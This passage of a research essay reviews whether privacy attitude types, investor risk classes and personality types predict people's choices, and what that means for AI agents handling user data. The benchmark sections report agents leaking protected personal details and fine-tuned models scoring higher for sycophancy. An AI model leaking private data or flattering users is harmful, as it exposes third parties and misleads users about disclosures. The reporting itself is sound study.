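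Other people disclose because refusing seems useless. Solove considers this rational, mainly because thousands of organizations may combine and analyze a person's data over many years, and nobody can keep track of them all. He also cites a 2019 Pew survey in which most Americans felt they had little control over the data that companies and the government collect. The survey is only suggestive evidence, because people who feel they have little control may still refuse to disclose.

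The Westin index looks especially odd when people are resigned to losing control of their information. Agreeing that consumers "have lost all control" counts toward being a fundamentalist, and Westin describes fundamentalists as wanting people to refuse to provide information. But someone who thinks control is already lost has less reason to refuse. If Ana's answer expresses resignation, the index counts her reason for providing information as a sign that she will refuse.

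What an agent can do for resigned users depends on why they gave up. Some find refusing too much work. An agent can do that work for them, so their past taps are a poor guide to what they would want from it. Others think companies already have their data, and an agent that refuses one more request won't change that. A designer could tell these users apart by asking, "Would you refuse if it took no effort?" and then, "Do you think it would make any difference?"

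### Whether there is a paradox at all

The privacy paradox got its name from a 2007 article by Norberg, Horne and Horne that compared what people intended to disclose with what they did disclose. Solove groups the usual responses into two arguments. According to the "behavior valuation argument", people's choices are better evidence than what they say, and they show that people don't value privacy much. According to the "behavior distortion argument", biases, ignorance and manipulative design distort those choices. An agent built on the valuation argument would copy Ana's past choices, while one built on the distortion argument would try to correct them.

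Solove thinks the distortion argument is the better of the two, but he rejects an assumption behind both. A stated attitude is about the value of privacy in general, including other people's privacy, while a choice reflects a judgment about the risk of one disclosure. Ana can consistently want strict privacy laws and think a weather app is harmless, so there is no paradox to explain.

Solove applies this to a German experiment in which people bought a DVD from one of two stores. The cheaper store charged one euro less but required the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for their year of birth and favorite color. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, although 75 percent said they had a very strong interest in data protection. He argues that the buyers saw little danger because European law restricted what the store could do with the data.

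That is plausible, but the buyers' view of the risk is inferred from the choice it is meant to explain. Used this way, the argument could explain any disclosure. It is stronger where the pattern of choices suggests a particular fear. In Zeynep Tufekci's study of social media profiles, the odds of listing a phone number were three times as high for men as for women, though many participants shared their religion or sexual orientation. Solove suggests that the women wanted to avoid unwanted contact. The link Woodruff and colleagues found between perceived risk and unwillingness to disclose also fits his argument.

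Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, respond that the dispute is partly about the word "paradox", which can mean a real contradiction or only an apparent one. Explaining a gap between attitudes and behavior does not remove it. They also point to gaps that Solove's distinction between general and specific doesn't explain. In one study, for example, people's specific attitudes toward app privacy did not predict which apps they downloaded.

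For designing an agent, Colnago and colleagues have the stronger argument, because a type that fails to predict a user's decisions is no more useful if the user turns out to be consistent. But Solove's distinction suggests a better question to ask users, which is what harms they fear, such as being stalked or paying a higher insurance premium. The agent could then look for requests that might lead to those harms.

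### Protection without worry

Colnago and colleagues also found the opposite gap, where people protect data they say they don't worry about. They collected 77 protective behaviors, such as lowering one's voice during a sensitive conversation or blocking people on social media. Then they asked 255 Americans how often they did ten of these, chosen at random for each person. On average, participants had done 7.7 of the ten at least once. Three days later, the researchers invited them back to respond to 45 statements about privacy, 20 of which matched the behaviors they had seen.

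Of the 73 people in the final sample, 52 (71 percent) showed at least one mismatch between a dismissive answer and a protective behavior. This was a low threshold, since one of each could be enough. Many of these people also rejected the suggestion that they might not care much about privacy. Excluding them lowers the figure to 27 percent. Because the sample was small and self-selected, the reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages.

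General mismatches most often arose because the protective behavior had reduced the worry. One participant wasn't worried about people seeing their information because of "all the settings I have in place". An agent that relaxed those settings because the user seemed "unconcerned" would remove the reason they weren't worried. Other people worried only in certain cases. One was usually fine with public Wi-Fi but wouldn't use it for banking.

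People also held preferences without the matching worries. In about 67 percent of the cases where people took a protective step but denied the matching worry, they agreed with the matching preference. Someone can be unworried about strangers reading their messages and still not want them to. Questionnaires about concern don't measure these preferences, so designers would do better to ask users what they want than what worries them.

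### Whether the attitude should outrank the choice

A remedy that suits one explanation can fail under another. If Ana is misinformed about the weather app, asking her a more specific question will only record her mistake more precisely. If she is resigned, telling her what the app does with her location won't help, since she already assumes the worst. If she fears stalkers, modeling the context won't reveal that, since most people don't share her fear.

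Defenders of attitude-based types can instead propose trusting people's attitudes over their choices. They can argue that people choose in a hurry, on screens that companies design, without knowing what will happen to their data. When people answer a survey, no company is pressing them and they have nothing to gain by giving in. Their general concern is also fairly stable, as the German panel shows. If the choices are distorted, a type's failure to predict them doesn't show that the type is wrong. An agent can also give people the privacy they have always said they wanted, because it can keep refusing requests for their data without getting tired.

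This is the strongest argument for using a type as a target, and it is partly right. The ETH Zurich study showed that first choices can be unreliable, so an agent shouldn't treat every past tap as the user's considered view.

But if distorted choices were hiding a real link, the types should do much better once the distortions are gone, and researchers have in effect tested this. Woodruff and colleagues' participants reacted to stated outcomes, with no small print to miss and no manipulative screen, yet the types still failed to predict their reactions. In Martin and Nissenbaum's vignette survey, respondents' type still mattered little, even though they had no tempting reward or tiring menus to deal with. Hypothetical questions may not remove every distortion, and a resigned person could answer them in a resigned way. Even so, both results are hard to reconcile with a strong hidden link.

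Attitudes can be distorted too. Solove notes that people are often unsure of their own privacy preferences. Hoofnagle and Urban's result is also a problem for the defense, though it seems at first to support it. The pragmatists who decided more like fundamentalists once they knew the rules had given their original answers without knowing them. An agent that put those answers above their choices would have held them to a type that didn't fit them.

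The defense works better for attitudes that are specific and informed. If Ana knows how weather apps make money and says that no company may sell her location, her agent should follow that statement rather than a hurried tap on "allow". Her three answers to the Westin statements don't justify overriding the tap, because someone could give the same answers and still be content for a weather app to sell their location.

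## Investor risk classes and personality types

None of the three questions in the Westin index is about the person answering. A better survey might sort people into types that do predict what they want. Investment firms and psychologists ask longer, more personal questions, and researchers in both fields have enough data to check how predictive the answers are.

### How a questionnaire becomes a portfolio

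An investment firm usually asks new clients about their income, savings, investing experience, how soon they will need the money and how they feel about losses. The firm uses the answers to put each client in a risk class such as "cautious" or "aggressive", and an adviser or a program invests accordingly. The main decision is how much to put in stocks, which tend to earn more than bonds but can fall sharply.

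In a textbook model that goes back to Robert Merton, the client's dislike of risk settles this decision:

proportion in stocks = (expected return on stocks − safe return) / (γ × σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of stock returns, and γ measures how much the client dislikes risk. Suppose stocks earn 5 percentage points more than a safe investment and their returns have a standard deviation of 18 percent. A client with a γ of 2 should hold about 77 percent in stocks, and one with a γ of 4 about 39 percent.

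Investors don't know their own γ, so firms describe risk attitudes in words. The working-paper version of *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) describes the "Know Your Client" form that advisers at Canadian firms filled in before recommending funds. The form listed levels of risk tolerance from "very low" to "high", each with a short description and examples of suitable funds. A "low to moderate" client, for instance, wanted to limit losses while keeping up with inflation, and the examples included bond funds and balanced funds.

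### What the form explains

The published version of *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used records from four Canadian firms, covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The average share of clients' portfolios held in stocks differed by risk class, from 40 percent for the least risk-tolerant clients to 80 percent for the most risk-tolerant.

Yet all the client traits together, including risk tolerance, age, investment horizon and financial knowledge, explained only 12 percent of the variation in how much clients held in stocks. Knowing them would reduce the typical error in predicting a client's holdings by about 6 percent. The gap between 40 and 80 percent is misleading because it compares the two ends of the scale, while 52 percent of clients were in one class, "moderate", which, like Westin's "pragmatist" label, is the least informative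 about the people in it.

The adviser's identity alone explained 22 percent of the variation, compared with 12 percent for the client traits, and the two together explained 30 percent. Cautious clients might choose cautious advisers, so Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned. These clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients held and toward what the new adviser's clients held. The amount of stock in an adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted the amount in their clients' portfolios.

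Client traits were even less useful for explaining decisions that the form didn't ask about. They explained 4 percent of the variation in the share of stock money invested in Canadian funds, and the adviser's identity explained another 24 percent.

These figures show how closely portfolios follow the form, not how well the form measures what clients want. If a program gave every client in a class the same portfolio, the class would explain 100 percent of the variation, even if the form had misclassified every client. The 12 percent could mean that advisers ignored good information or that they were right to discount a crude form, though the influence of the advisers' own portfolios makes the second explanation less likely. To judge the questions, researchers have to compare the answers with other measures of the same people.

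### Asking about risk and watching people gamble

Many economists distrust survey questions about risk because people have no money at stake when they answer, and prefer to watch people bet real money. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*. They gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin a full day of tests, which produced 39 measures of three kinds. Stated measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, in general or in areas such as investing. Behavioral measures came from tasks, most of them with real payoffs, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a virtual balloon that might burst. Frequency measures asked how often people did risky things in real life, such as smoking or gambling. Six months later, 109 participants repeated the tests.

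| Kind of measure | Correlation with the same measure six months later | Average correlation with others of its kind | Average correlation with reported risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Behavioral | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Reported activities | 0.65 | 0.18 | |

People's answers to the questions were more stable than their choices in the tasks, more consistent with one another, and more closely related to the risks they said they took. People who took big risks in the balloon task were hardly more likely than others to choose the risky lottery. An investment firm that replaced its questionnaire with a betting game would probably learn less about its clients.

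Stated and behavioral measures were also barely correlated, averaging 0.06. Unreliable measures can make a correlation look weaker than it is, but correcting for the average reliabilities in the table raises the figure only to about 0.11 (0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46)). The two kinds of measure seem to capture largely different things.

The reported activities are self-reports too, so people who like to appear daring could exaggerate in both places. This may explain part of the 0.13, but it doesn't explain why results are inconsistent across tasks. Research on impulsivity, a related trait, also supports self-reports. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people's descriptions of their own impulsivity correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, compared with about 0.1 for behavioral tasks.

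Combining many measures worked better still. The team extracted a general factor, a single score for what the measures have in common, and scores taken six months apart had a correlation of 0.85. This strongly supports the existence of a general and lasting willingness to take risks. But the factor accounted for only about 19 percent of the variation in the 39 measures. Much of the rest was specific to one measure or one area of life, such as health, recreation or money. A client who takes risks when skiing may avoid them when investing, so a firm would do better to ask about investments than about risk in general.

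A much larger analysis by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, supports most of this. It combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people and estimated reliability at 0.61 for stated measures and 0.25 for behavioral ones. Measures of different kinds again agreed weakly, with average correlations of around 0.1 or less. Agreement tended to be higher between measures that matched in both kind and area of life.

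Bagaïni and colleagues also point out that few studies test whether any of these measures predict objective outcomes, such as what people hold in their portfolios. There is therefore strong evidence that stated measures of risk are stable and agree with one another, but little evidence that they predict outcomes. Mata, Frey and colleagues note that major personality traits predict outcomes such as academic and professional achievement, but that comparable studies of risk preference are lacking.

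### Personality scales and the types made from them

Psychologists usually describe personality with scores on five scales, the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some researchers also group people with similar scores into types. They most often find three types, called resilient, overcontrolled (inhibited and anxious) and undercontrolled (impulsive and less agreeable).

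Types could in principle contain something that separate scores miss, because they describe how a person's traits combine. Asendorpf (2003), in *Head-to-head Comparison of the Predictive Validity of Personality Types and Dimensions*, tested this on 312 students in Berlin. He made types from their Big Five scores, then compared how well the types and the scores predicted other things about the same students. Three types provide less information than five scales, so he also tried six types to make the contest fairer. In a further test, he split each scale at the median into "high" and "low". The table gives the average variance explained:

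| Predictor | Shyness, sociability, loneliness and self-esteem | Social relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Three types | 14% | 4% |
| Six types | 21% | 6% |
| Five scales, each split in two | 24% | 7% |
| Five full scales | 36% | 8% |

The scales predicted better in both comparisons. Adding types to the full scales explained at most another 1 percent of the variance on average, so the scores already contained almost all the useful information in the types. Splitting the scales in two reduced the explained variance by about as much as theory predicts, since a median split should reduce 36 percent to about 23. Six types did slightly worse than these split scales, although the types were supposed to benefit from describing combinations of scores.

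The first column contains other questionnaire scores, some of which overlap with the Big Five. Sociability, for instance, is practically a part of extraversion. The second column contains more concrete facts and ratings, such as how many people a student was close to and how often they quarreled. The same five scales explained 36 percent of the variance in the first column but only 8 percent in the second.

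Types did better over the long term. Asendorpf also used teachers' descriptions of 99 children aged 4 to 6 to predict how their parents would rate their Big Five traits at 17. The scales explained an average of about 15 percent of the variance and three types explained about 11. In a sample this small, the five scales would explain noticeably more than the three types by chance alone, because three types amount to only two predictors. Adjusting for this narrows the gap to about 10 percent versus 9. The types predicted agreeableness slightly better than the scales did. Kerber, Roth and Herzberg (2021), in *Personality types revisited*, cite other studies in which types helped to predict outcomes such as aggressiveness, and describe the overall comparison with scales as mixed. Types made carefully from good scales can evidently keep much of the scales' predictive value, even if they seldom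 add to it.

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which is popular with employers, keeps less. It divides people in two on four scales, such as introversion and extraversion, and so produces 16 types. Critics have long complained that many people get a different type when they take it again, and the arithmetic suggests why. If scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of *r* between two sittings, the chance of landing on the same side of the middle both times is:

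P(same side) = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

If each of the four scales were as stable as Frey and colleagues' general risk factor (*r* = 0.85), a person would have an 82 percent chance of keeping any one letter but only a 46 percent chance of keeping all four (0.82 to the fourth power). As with the Westin types, many of the changes would occur among people who scored close to the dividing line.

### Four clusters among 1.5 million people

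In 2018, Martin Gerlach and colleagues reported four personality types in data from more than 1.5 million people, and newspapers called it a breakthrough. *On "New" Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019) explains their method. A clustering program first identified 13 groups. To remove spurious ones, the team checked whether each group was denser than it would be in scrambled data, where the five personality traits were unrelated. Four groups passed: "average", "role model", "reserved" and "self-centered". Two of them appeared in all four of the team's data sets, and the other two appeared in three.

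This check was stricter than anything in the privacy studies, and it showed that some combinations of traits are more common than others. Ones and Wiernik reply that psychologists already knew this, and that types would require clear gaps between groups. The four groups overlap heavily, and the center of each is within one standard deviation of the average on every trait. Gerlach himself compares the clusters to lumps in pancake batter in Live Science's *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*

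Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020), in their commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, showed that the density check, too, can accept groups that don't exist. They generated artificial data with a single lopsided hump and no groups. The program divided the hump into seven parts, and three passed the check as meaningful. Katahira and colleagues did not establish that this had happened with the real data, but the real scores were lopsided too.

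The types also leave many people out. Katahira and colleagues report that in a reanalysis of one of the data sets, only 42 percent of people belonged to any of the four types. Gerlach and his coauthors stood by their findings in *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), but shared their critics' concern about using the types prematurely to assess people.

*Towards a Typology of Risk Preference* (Frey, Duncan and Weber, 2020) reports a similar result for risk attitudes. It looked for groups among 3,123 American adults and found four profiles, which covered 66 percent of them. Researchers can leave the remaining third unclassified, but a firm that sells an agent has to describe such customers somehow, and the nearest profile would describe them poorly.

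### How much a better survey would help an agent

Westin's questions seem unusually weak as predictors. His types explained about 2 percent of the variance in people's reactions to scenarios, most of it probably due to chance, while the Big Five scales explained 8 percent of the variance in students' relationships. But even 8 percent is not much to act on. If half of all users would refuse a request, an agent using a predictor that explained 8 percent of the variance would match the user's wish about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A predictor that explained 36 percent, as the Big Five scales did for shyness and self-esteem, would raise that to about 70 percent.

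Replacing the scales with six types would reduce the 70 percent to about 65, but the 59 percent only to about 58. Full scores are therefore most useful when the decision closely resembles the survey's questions. When it doesn't, neither scores nor types predict much, as the compatibility principle would suggest. A user's extraversion score may help predict whether they would enjoy a client's party, but is of very little use for predicting whether they would want the client to know about their hospital appointment.

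## What a model does with a description of its user

Even a perfect user type reaches an agent as a few sentences of text, from which a language model has to work out what to tell a particular client. Guo and colleagues published the descriptions of Westin's types that they wrote for AgentCIScope, and these leave a good deal for the model to infer.

The pragmatist in these descriptions accepts only necessary disclosures. The fundamentalist distrusts organizations that ask for personal data, worries about who will end up seeing it, and would put up with slightly less convenient work to keep details from spreading. The unconcerned person trusts organizations, doesn't mind colleagues passing details around, and objects only when something is "plainly none of the recipient's business".

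Each description leaves a judgment to the model. When the client asks why Thursday's meeting has to move, the model must decide whether a client should know about a hospital appointment. The unconcerned description mentions colleagues but not clients, so the model must rely on what it learned in training about how people deal with clients. The reply may depend more on those general norms than on the user.

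The user's survey answers don't fill the gap, because the Westin statements don't ask how people feel about clients or colleagues knowing their business.

### Nine judgments and one deciding vote

Guo and colleagues use the three characters to draw up their list of private items. A model judges each item three times in each character, with the same task and recipient each time. An item stays on the list only if all nine judgments oppose disclosure.

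One item that passed was an agent's background-check note to a hiring manager, which disclosed an applicant's criminal record. As the pragmatist, the model wrote that the recruiters could summarize the applicant's status without the note. As the unconcerned person, it called the note plainly none of the manager's business, wording that comes almost verbatim from its instructions. In both cases, the model spoke as the applicant, although the agent works for a recruiting coordinator. Knowing the coordinator's own type wouldn't help here, because being relaxed about her own data doesn't entitle her to be relaxed about an applicant's.

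The list includes only items that all three types agree to keep private, and the unconcerned type largely determines which items those are. If even an unconcerned person wants to keep an item private, the other two types should want to as well. If the model played the characters perfectly, the unconcerned one alone would produce the same list.

Real models are less consistent, so the other characters may catch a few more items. Suppose a model judging a borderline item objects 70 percent of the time as the unconcerned person, 95 percent as the pragmatist and 99 percent as the fundamentalist. If the judgments are independent, it would object in all three unconcerned judgments 34 percent of the time and in all nine judgments 29 percent of the time, so the six extra judgments would make little difference. Guo and colleagues don't report how often a stricter character was the only one to accept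 a disclosure.

A human annotator agreed with the list on about 148 of the 157 protected items in a sample of 50 tasks, although the check also tested the other filters, such as a comparison with privacy law. In one example of disagreement, the annotator thought hotel staff could properly learn some of a guest's personal preferences, since this might improve the service. The model had judged three times, while playing an unconcerned person, that those items should be protected, so its idea of an unconcerned person was stricter than the annotator.

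Requiring unanimity also removes the cases in which a user's type would matter. If the fundamentalist would withhold the words "a medical appointment" and the unconcerned person would not, the item is excluded. AgentCIScope can therefore show whether agents leak what nearly everyone would keep private, but not whether they adapt to their users.

Agents did badly even by that basic standard. Guo and colleagues tested twelve agents on 936 tasks. On a single run, the agents leaked at least one protected item in 32.5 to 94.4 percent of the tasks, depending on the agent. The rates are high partly because the team kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked something. On average, the agents leaked 84.7 percent of protected personal preferences but only 17.1 percent of credit card details. None of the agents received a user type, so the results don't show whether one would have helped.

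### A type label and a person's own words

In *PrivacyReasoner*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what a type label adds. They had a model write the comment that a particular user of Hacker News, a technology forum, would post on a story about privacy. A second model identified which of 14 privacy concerns, such as data leaks or a lack of consent, appeared in the generated comment and in the user's real one.

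In one version, a model first read the user's past comments and assigned the user one of the five personas that Dupree and colleagues had found. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and are higher when a model includes the user's real concerns and lower when it adds others.

| What the model had to go on | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.335 |
| The user's privacy persona | 0.403 |
| The user's most relevant past comments | 0.449 |
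| Notes on the user's experiences and outlook, filtered for the story | 0.473 |

The persona produced about half of the full method's improvement. This is a respectable result for a short label and gives some support for using a type as a prior. But the persona came from the user's own comments on the same forum, and a survey answered years earlier might do worse. The sample prompt also includes an instruction to consider the user's history, so the model may have had more information than the label. The test covers what people complain about, which may differ from what they would share.

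The sample prompt shows that a description can differ from the user type it is based on. Dupree and colleagues rated the technician's knowledge as medium, but the prompt tells the model that it is "highly knowledgeable about technology". An agent with that prompt might skip explanations that a real technician would want.

### Blanket distrust

A general description can also make a model ignore the situation. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 earlier studies of real people. Four tests compare answers to questionnaires, eleven compare behavior in experiments, and fifteen check whether relationships hold, such as whether more worried people also see more risk. The twelve models tested averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

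Those averages are hard to interpret. In the behavior tests, the score depends on a ratio *r*, which is how common a behavior is among simulated people in one condition divided by how common it is in the other:

score = 50 × *r*, if *r* is 1 or less

score = 50 + 50 × ln(*r*) / ln(100), if *r* is between 1 and 100

A model that ignores the difference between the conditions has a ratio of 1 and scores 50. The formula leaves out the size of the effect in the original study. If real people were 1.4 times as likely to disclose something on a casual website as on a formal one, a model that reproduced this exactly would score about 54, while one that exaggerated the ratio to 4 would score about 65. The average of 56 on the behavior tests therefore means the models tended to get the direction of effects right, but it doesn't show how accurate they were. All the scores concern populations rather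 than individuals.

Individual tests are more informative about user types. One test was based on a study of whether people disclose more when a website links to its privacy policy. When the persona described a general attitude to privacy and security, as a Westin type does, 99 or 100 out of 100 simulated people gave false information, with or without the link. When the persona was written for the situation, all 100 gave false information without the link, but only 21 did with it. Li and colleagues describe the second result as close to the original finding.

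The comparison favors the specific personas, because a model wrote them around the behavior being tested. Nobody can write a new persona for every request an agent will receive. Specific personas also backfired on questionnaires. On a question about shredding or burning personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated people with specific personas chose the highest answer, compared with 461 of 759 with general ones.

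General personas scored highest on the questionnaires, averaging 72, and specific personas scored lowest, averaging 54. On the behavior tests, the specific personas did best. The compatibility principle would predict both results. A general attitude in the prompt helps a model answer general questions, but an agent mostly faces specific ones.

Li and colleagues also told the models to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk as people do in everyday life, in effect asking every persona to behave like Westin's pragmatist. The instruction raised the behavior scores by about 3 points on average and lowered the questionnaire scores by about 2. The explanations changed much more than the decisions. In one test, the word "benefit" appeared in 61 of 100 explanations, up from 13, while the number of simulated people who refused to disclose rose from 79 to 90. Pragmatic-sounding reasons are therefore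 poor evidence that an agent is making a pragmatist's decisions.

The newest models in these tests were GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and today's leading models are far more capable. But among the models tested, the more capable ones didn't reliably score higher. GPT-4.1 averaged 50, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini averaged 61, and giving GPT-5 more time to reason slightly lowered its score. Li and colleagues suggest that stronger models may act too sensibly to imitate people who decide in a hurry.

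### People as caricatures

Models also tend to exaggerate how much a description reveals about a person. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models descriptions of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, each with 31 details such as age, income, country and personal values. The models then answered 15 questions as if they were each participant, on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. The details explained 19 percent of the variance in the participants' own answers, but 70 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 73 percent in GPT-5-mini's.

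The gap can be much wider for a single detail. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variance in real people's confidence in banks, but as much as 67 percent of the variance in a model's answers. For gender-role attitudes, the figures are about 10 percent and 60 to 69 percent. The bank question is more comparable to Westin's types, which are similarly weak predictors.

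Exaggeration does the most harm when people of different types mostly want the same thing. Suppose 90 percent of fundamentalists and 80 percent of the unconcerned would refuse to let a client know the name of their clinic. An agent that always withheld the name would satisfy most people in both groups. One that took "unconcerned" as permission to disclose it would satisfy only 20 percent of the unconcerned, even though their type is correct. Martin and Nissenbaum's survey suggests that such cases are common, since people of all three types largely agreed on what violates privacy.

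Some evidence is more favorable to personas. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with personas predict the spread of people's answers better on questions where people differ a lot than on questions where they mostly agree. Without personas, the reverse is true. Relevant details can apparently help a model reproduce real disagreement, though the same results would appear if personas made simulated people differ on every question, whether or not real people do. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found no consistent overall gain from detailed personas on a set of World Values Survey questions. Their effects were concentrated in a few questions and small groups.

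Models may be especially prone to exaggerating a privacy label. Suchecki and Florès found that the detail closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the model's answer. When they withheld the three most influential details, the model relied on a few of the others. They didn't test privacy questions, but "privacy fundamentalist" is close in meaning to almost any request for personal data. A developer might well also put nothing else about the user in the prompt.

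Asking the model the same question again doesn't restore the differences between real people. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, its answers varied between runs only 12 percent as much as real answers vary after accounting for the persona. Having a model judge three times as an unconcerned user, as in AgentCIScope, can show whether the model is consistent, but it is a poor substitute for asking three unconcerned people.

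### What a general description leaves out

The models' answers were only weakly related to those of the people they were playing, with correlations of 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, help to explain why. They used a survey in which about 2,000 people answered the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they divided the remaining variance into three parts:

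| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| A person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others | 6.4% |
| A person's lasting reaction to the particular question | 54.8% |
| Changes from one occasion to the next | 38.8% |

Most of the differences between people were therefore stable but specific to each question. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency and about a tenth of the specific reactions. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 percent of the specific reactions.

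A type describes a general tendency, so even a perfect type would miss the largest share. The exact shares may differ for privacy, because the survey covered many subjects and people's answers to privacy questions are probably more closely related. Still, someone who shares their location freely but guards their medical records has the kind of preference in the second row, and an agent needs to handle both the location and the records correctly.

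Longer descriptions helped only slightly. In a related set of studies, a model with an empty persona explained 0.1 percent of the variance that remained after subtracting the average answers. Demographic details raised this to 2.2 percent, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4 percent. In all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, guessing the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the model's predictions.

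The result was better where the description was probably relevant to the question. On questions about which policies participants supported, the specific reactions that the model recovered accounted for 13.4 percent of the variance, compared with 0.4 percent on other questions. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the personas lacked information relevant to the other questions or the model failed to use it. For privacy requests, a developer could find out by adding a few of the user's specific answers to the prompt and checking whether the agent's decisions improve.

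### Four models and 530 people

Predicting someone's answers is different from acting in a way they like, so the people whom a model is supposed to suit should also judge it. In *PRISM-X*, 530 people from 52 countries did so. They had all taken part in an earlier study in 2023, in which they described how they wanted AI to behave and rated many replies from language models. Two years later, they compared four models blind:

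- A generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).
- The same model after preference fine-tuning on all the earlier participants' ratings.
- A version that was also tuned to the individual, with a short list of learned numbers standing for each user.
- A model with a profile of the user in its prompt.

Each participant completed four rounds. They could talk about anything in one round, and the others were about their values, a controversial subject and their emotional well-being. They wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each model and picked the best. Then they talked to all four models for at least two minutes before rating them.

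| Model | First choice | Average rating (0–100) compared with the generic model | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | 355 characters |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | | 306 characters |
| Prompted with a user profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 characters |

Both tuned models beat the generic one, but most of the benefit came from learning what people in general like, and tuning to the individual added little. Individual tuning's lead over pooled tuning in first choices was borderline significant, and participants ranked neither first significantly more often after the full conversations. On the 100-point scale, the two differed by about 1.5 points.

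The prompted model came last, even though it had information about the user. Its replies were the shortest, and participants preferred longer ones. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a reply being chosen. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the generic model's, which at that rate would make its odds about 0.82 times the generic model's (1.57 to the power of −0.44). The observed figure was 0.80, so length could account for nearly all of the deficit. When the researchers adjusted for length, the deficit in choices and rankings was no longer significant, while the individually tuned model kept a significant lead. The profiles probably did little harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

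The prompted model came in four versions, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters and either a short or a long profile. The short profile listed demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. The long one added a GPT-4o summary of the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings. Average ratings were 52 with the short profile and 59 with the long one, compared with roughly 59 for the generic model. These were small models with simple prompts, and the researchers expect prompting to work better in the most advanced models. *PRISM-X* is therefore weak evidence about what a leading model would do with the same profile today.

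On ten-point scales, the tuned models also scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy, meaning flattery and needless agreement, and 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend rather than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait. With length and other traits held equal, each extra point of sycophancy added 2.25 points to a conversation's rating, so the rise in sycophancy could account for about one point of the tuned models' lead. How pleasant a conversation feels is a poor way to judge an agent that handles personal data, because a sycophantic agent might praise a user's decision to share her contacts when it should have told her about the advertising.

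### What the results imply for attitude types

None of the profiles in *PRISM-X* included an attitude type such as "privacy pragmatist". A type is more relevant to what a user wants than their age or employment, but it contains far less information than a summary of their own ratings and preferences. If that summary produced no net improvement, adding a type to a similar model's prompt is unlikely to make its conversation noticeably better.

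The study provides less evidence about requests for data, since participants never judged what a model disclosed about them. A privacy type is at least relevant to such requests, and Tu and colleagues' result suggests that a label can carry some information. The small gap between the two tuned models may be the more useful finding for a developer. It suggests teaching an agent what most people accept before fitting it to a type, as do the leaks in AgentCIScope.

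Participants also rated how acceptable they found different kinds of personalization. Methods that rely on what users deliberately state or rate averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from other data averaged 53. Using psychological characteristics was among the least popular methods. A privacy type belongs partly to both groups, because users answer the survey deliberately but may not expect their answers to result in a psychological label.

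### Simulated users

The researchers repeated the whole experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, stated preferences and description of their values. This tests whether personas can stand in for real participants. The simulated users reproduced the overall popularity of the four models almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 or more, though there were only four models to rank.

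They did much worse at matching individuals. The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and random rankings average 0. When GPT-4o read a participant's real conversations and ranked the models, its average tau was 0.22, meaning it put about 61 percent of pairs in the participant's order. When it held its own conversations first, the average fell to 0.11, or about 56 percent of pairs. Participants' own rankings and ratings from the same round didn't match perfectly either, with a tau of 0.57, or about 79 percent of pairs.

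The simulated users also behaved unlike real ones. They flattered the assistant and repeated details from their profiles, much as the model in AgentCIScope repeated its instructions. They tended to choose safe policy topics such as remote work, while real people brought up abortion and immigration. A developer who tested a privacy agent on such users could miss the sensitive conversations where disclosure matters most.

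Order affected the simulated users more than it affected people. After holding their own conversations, the simulated users ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 percent of the time and the one in the last position 7.2 percent of the time. For real participants, the figures were 24.1 and 28.6 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer simulation methods may do better. But a developer who uses simulated fundamentalists and pragmatists to compare two versions of an agent should run every comparison in both orders, since otherwise one version may win just because it came first.

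## Predicting privacy choices from attitudes and from past choices

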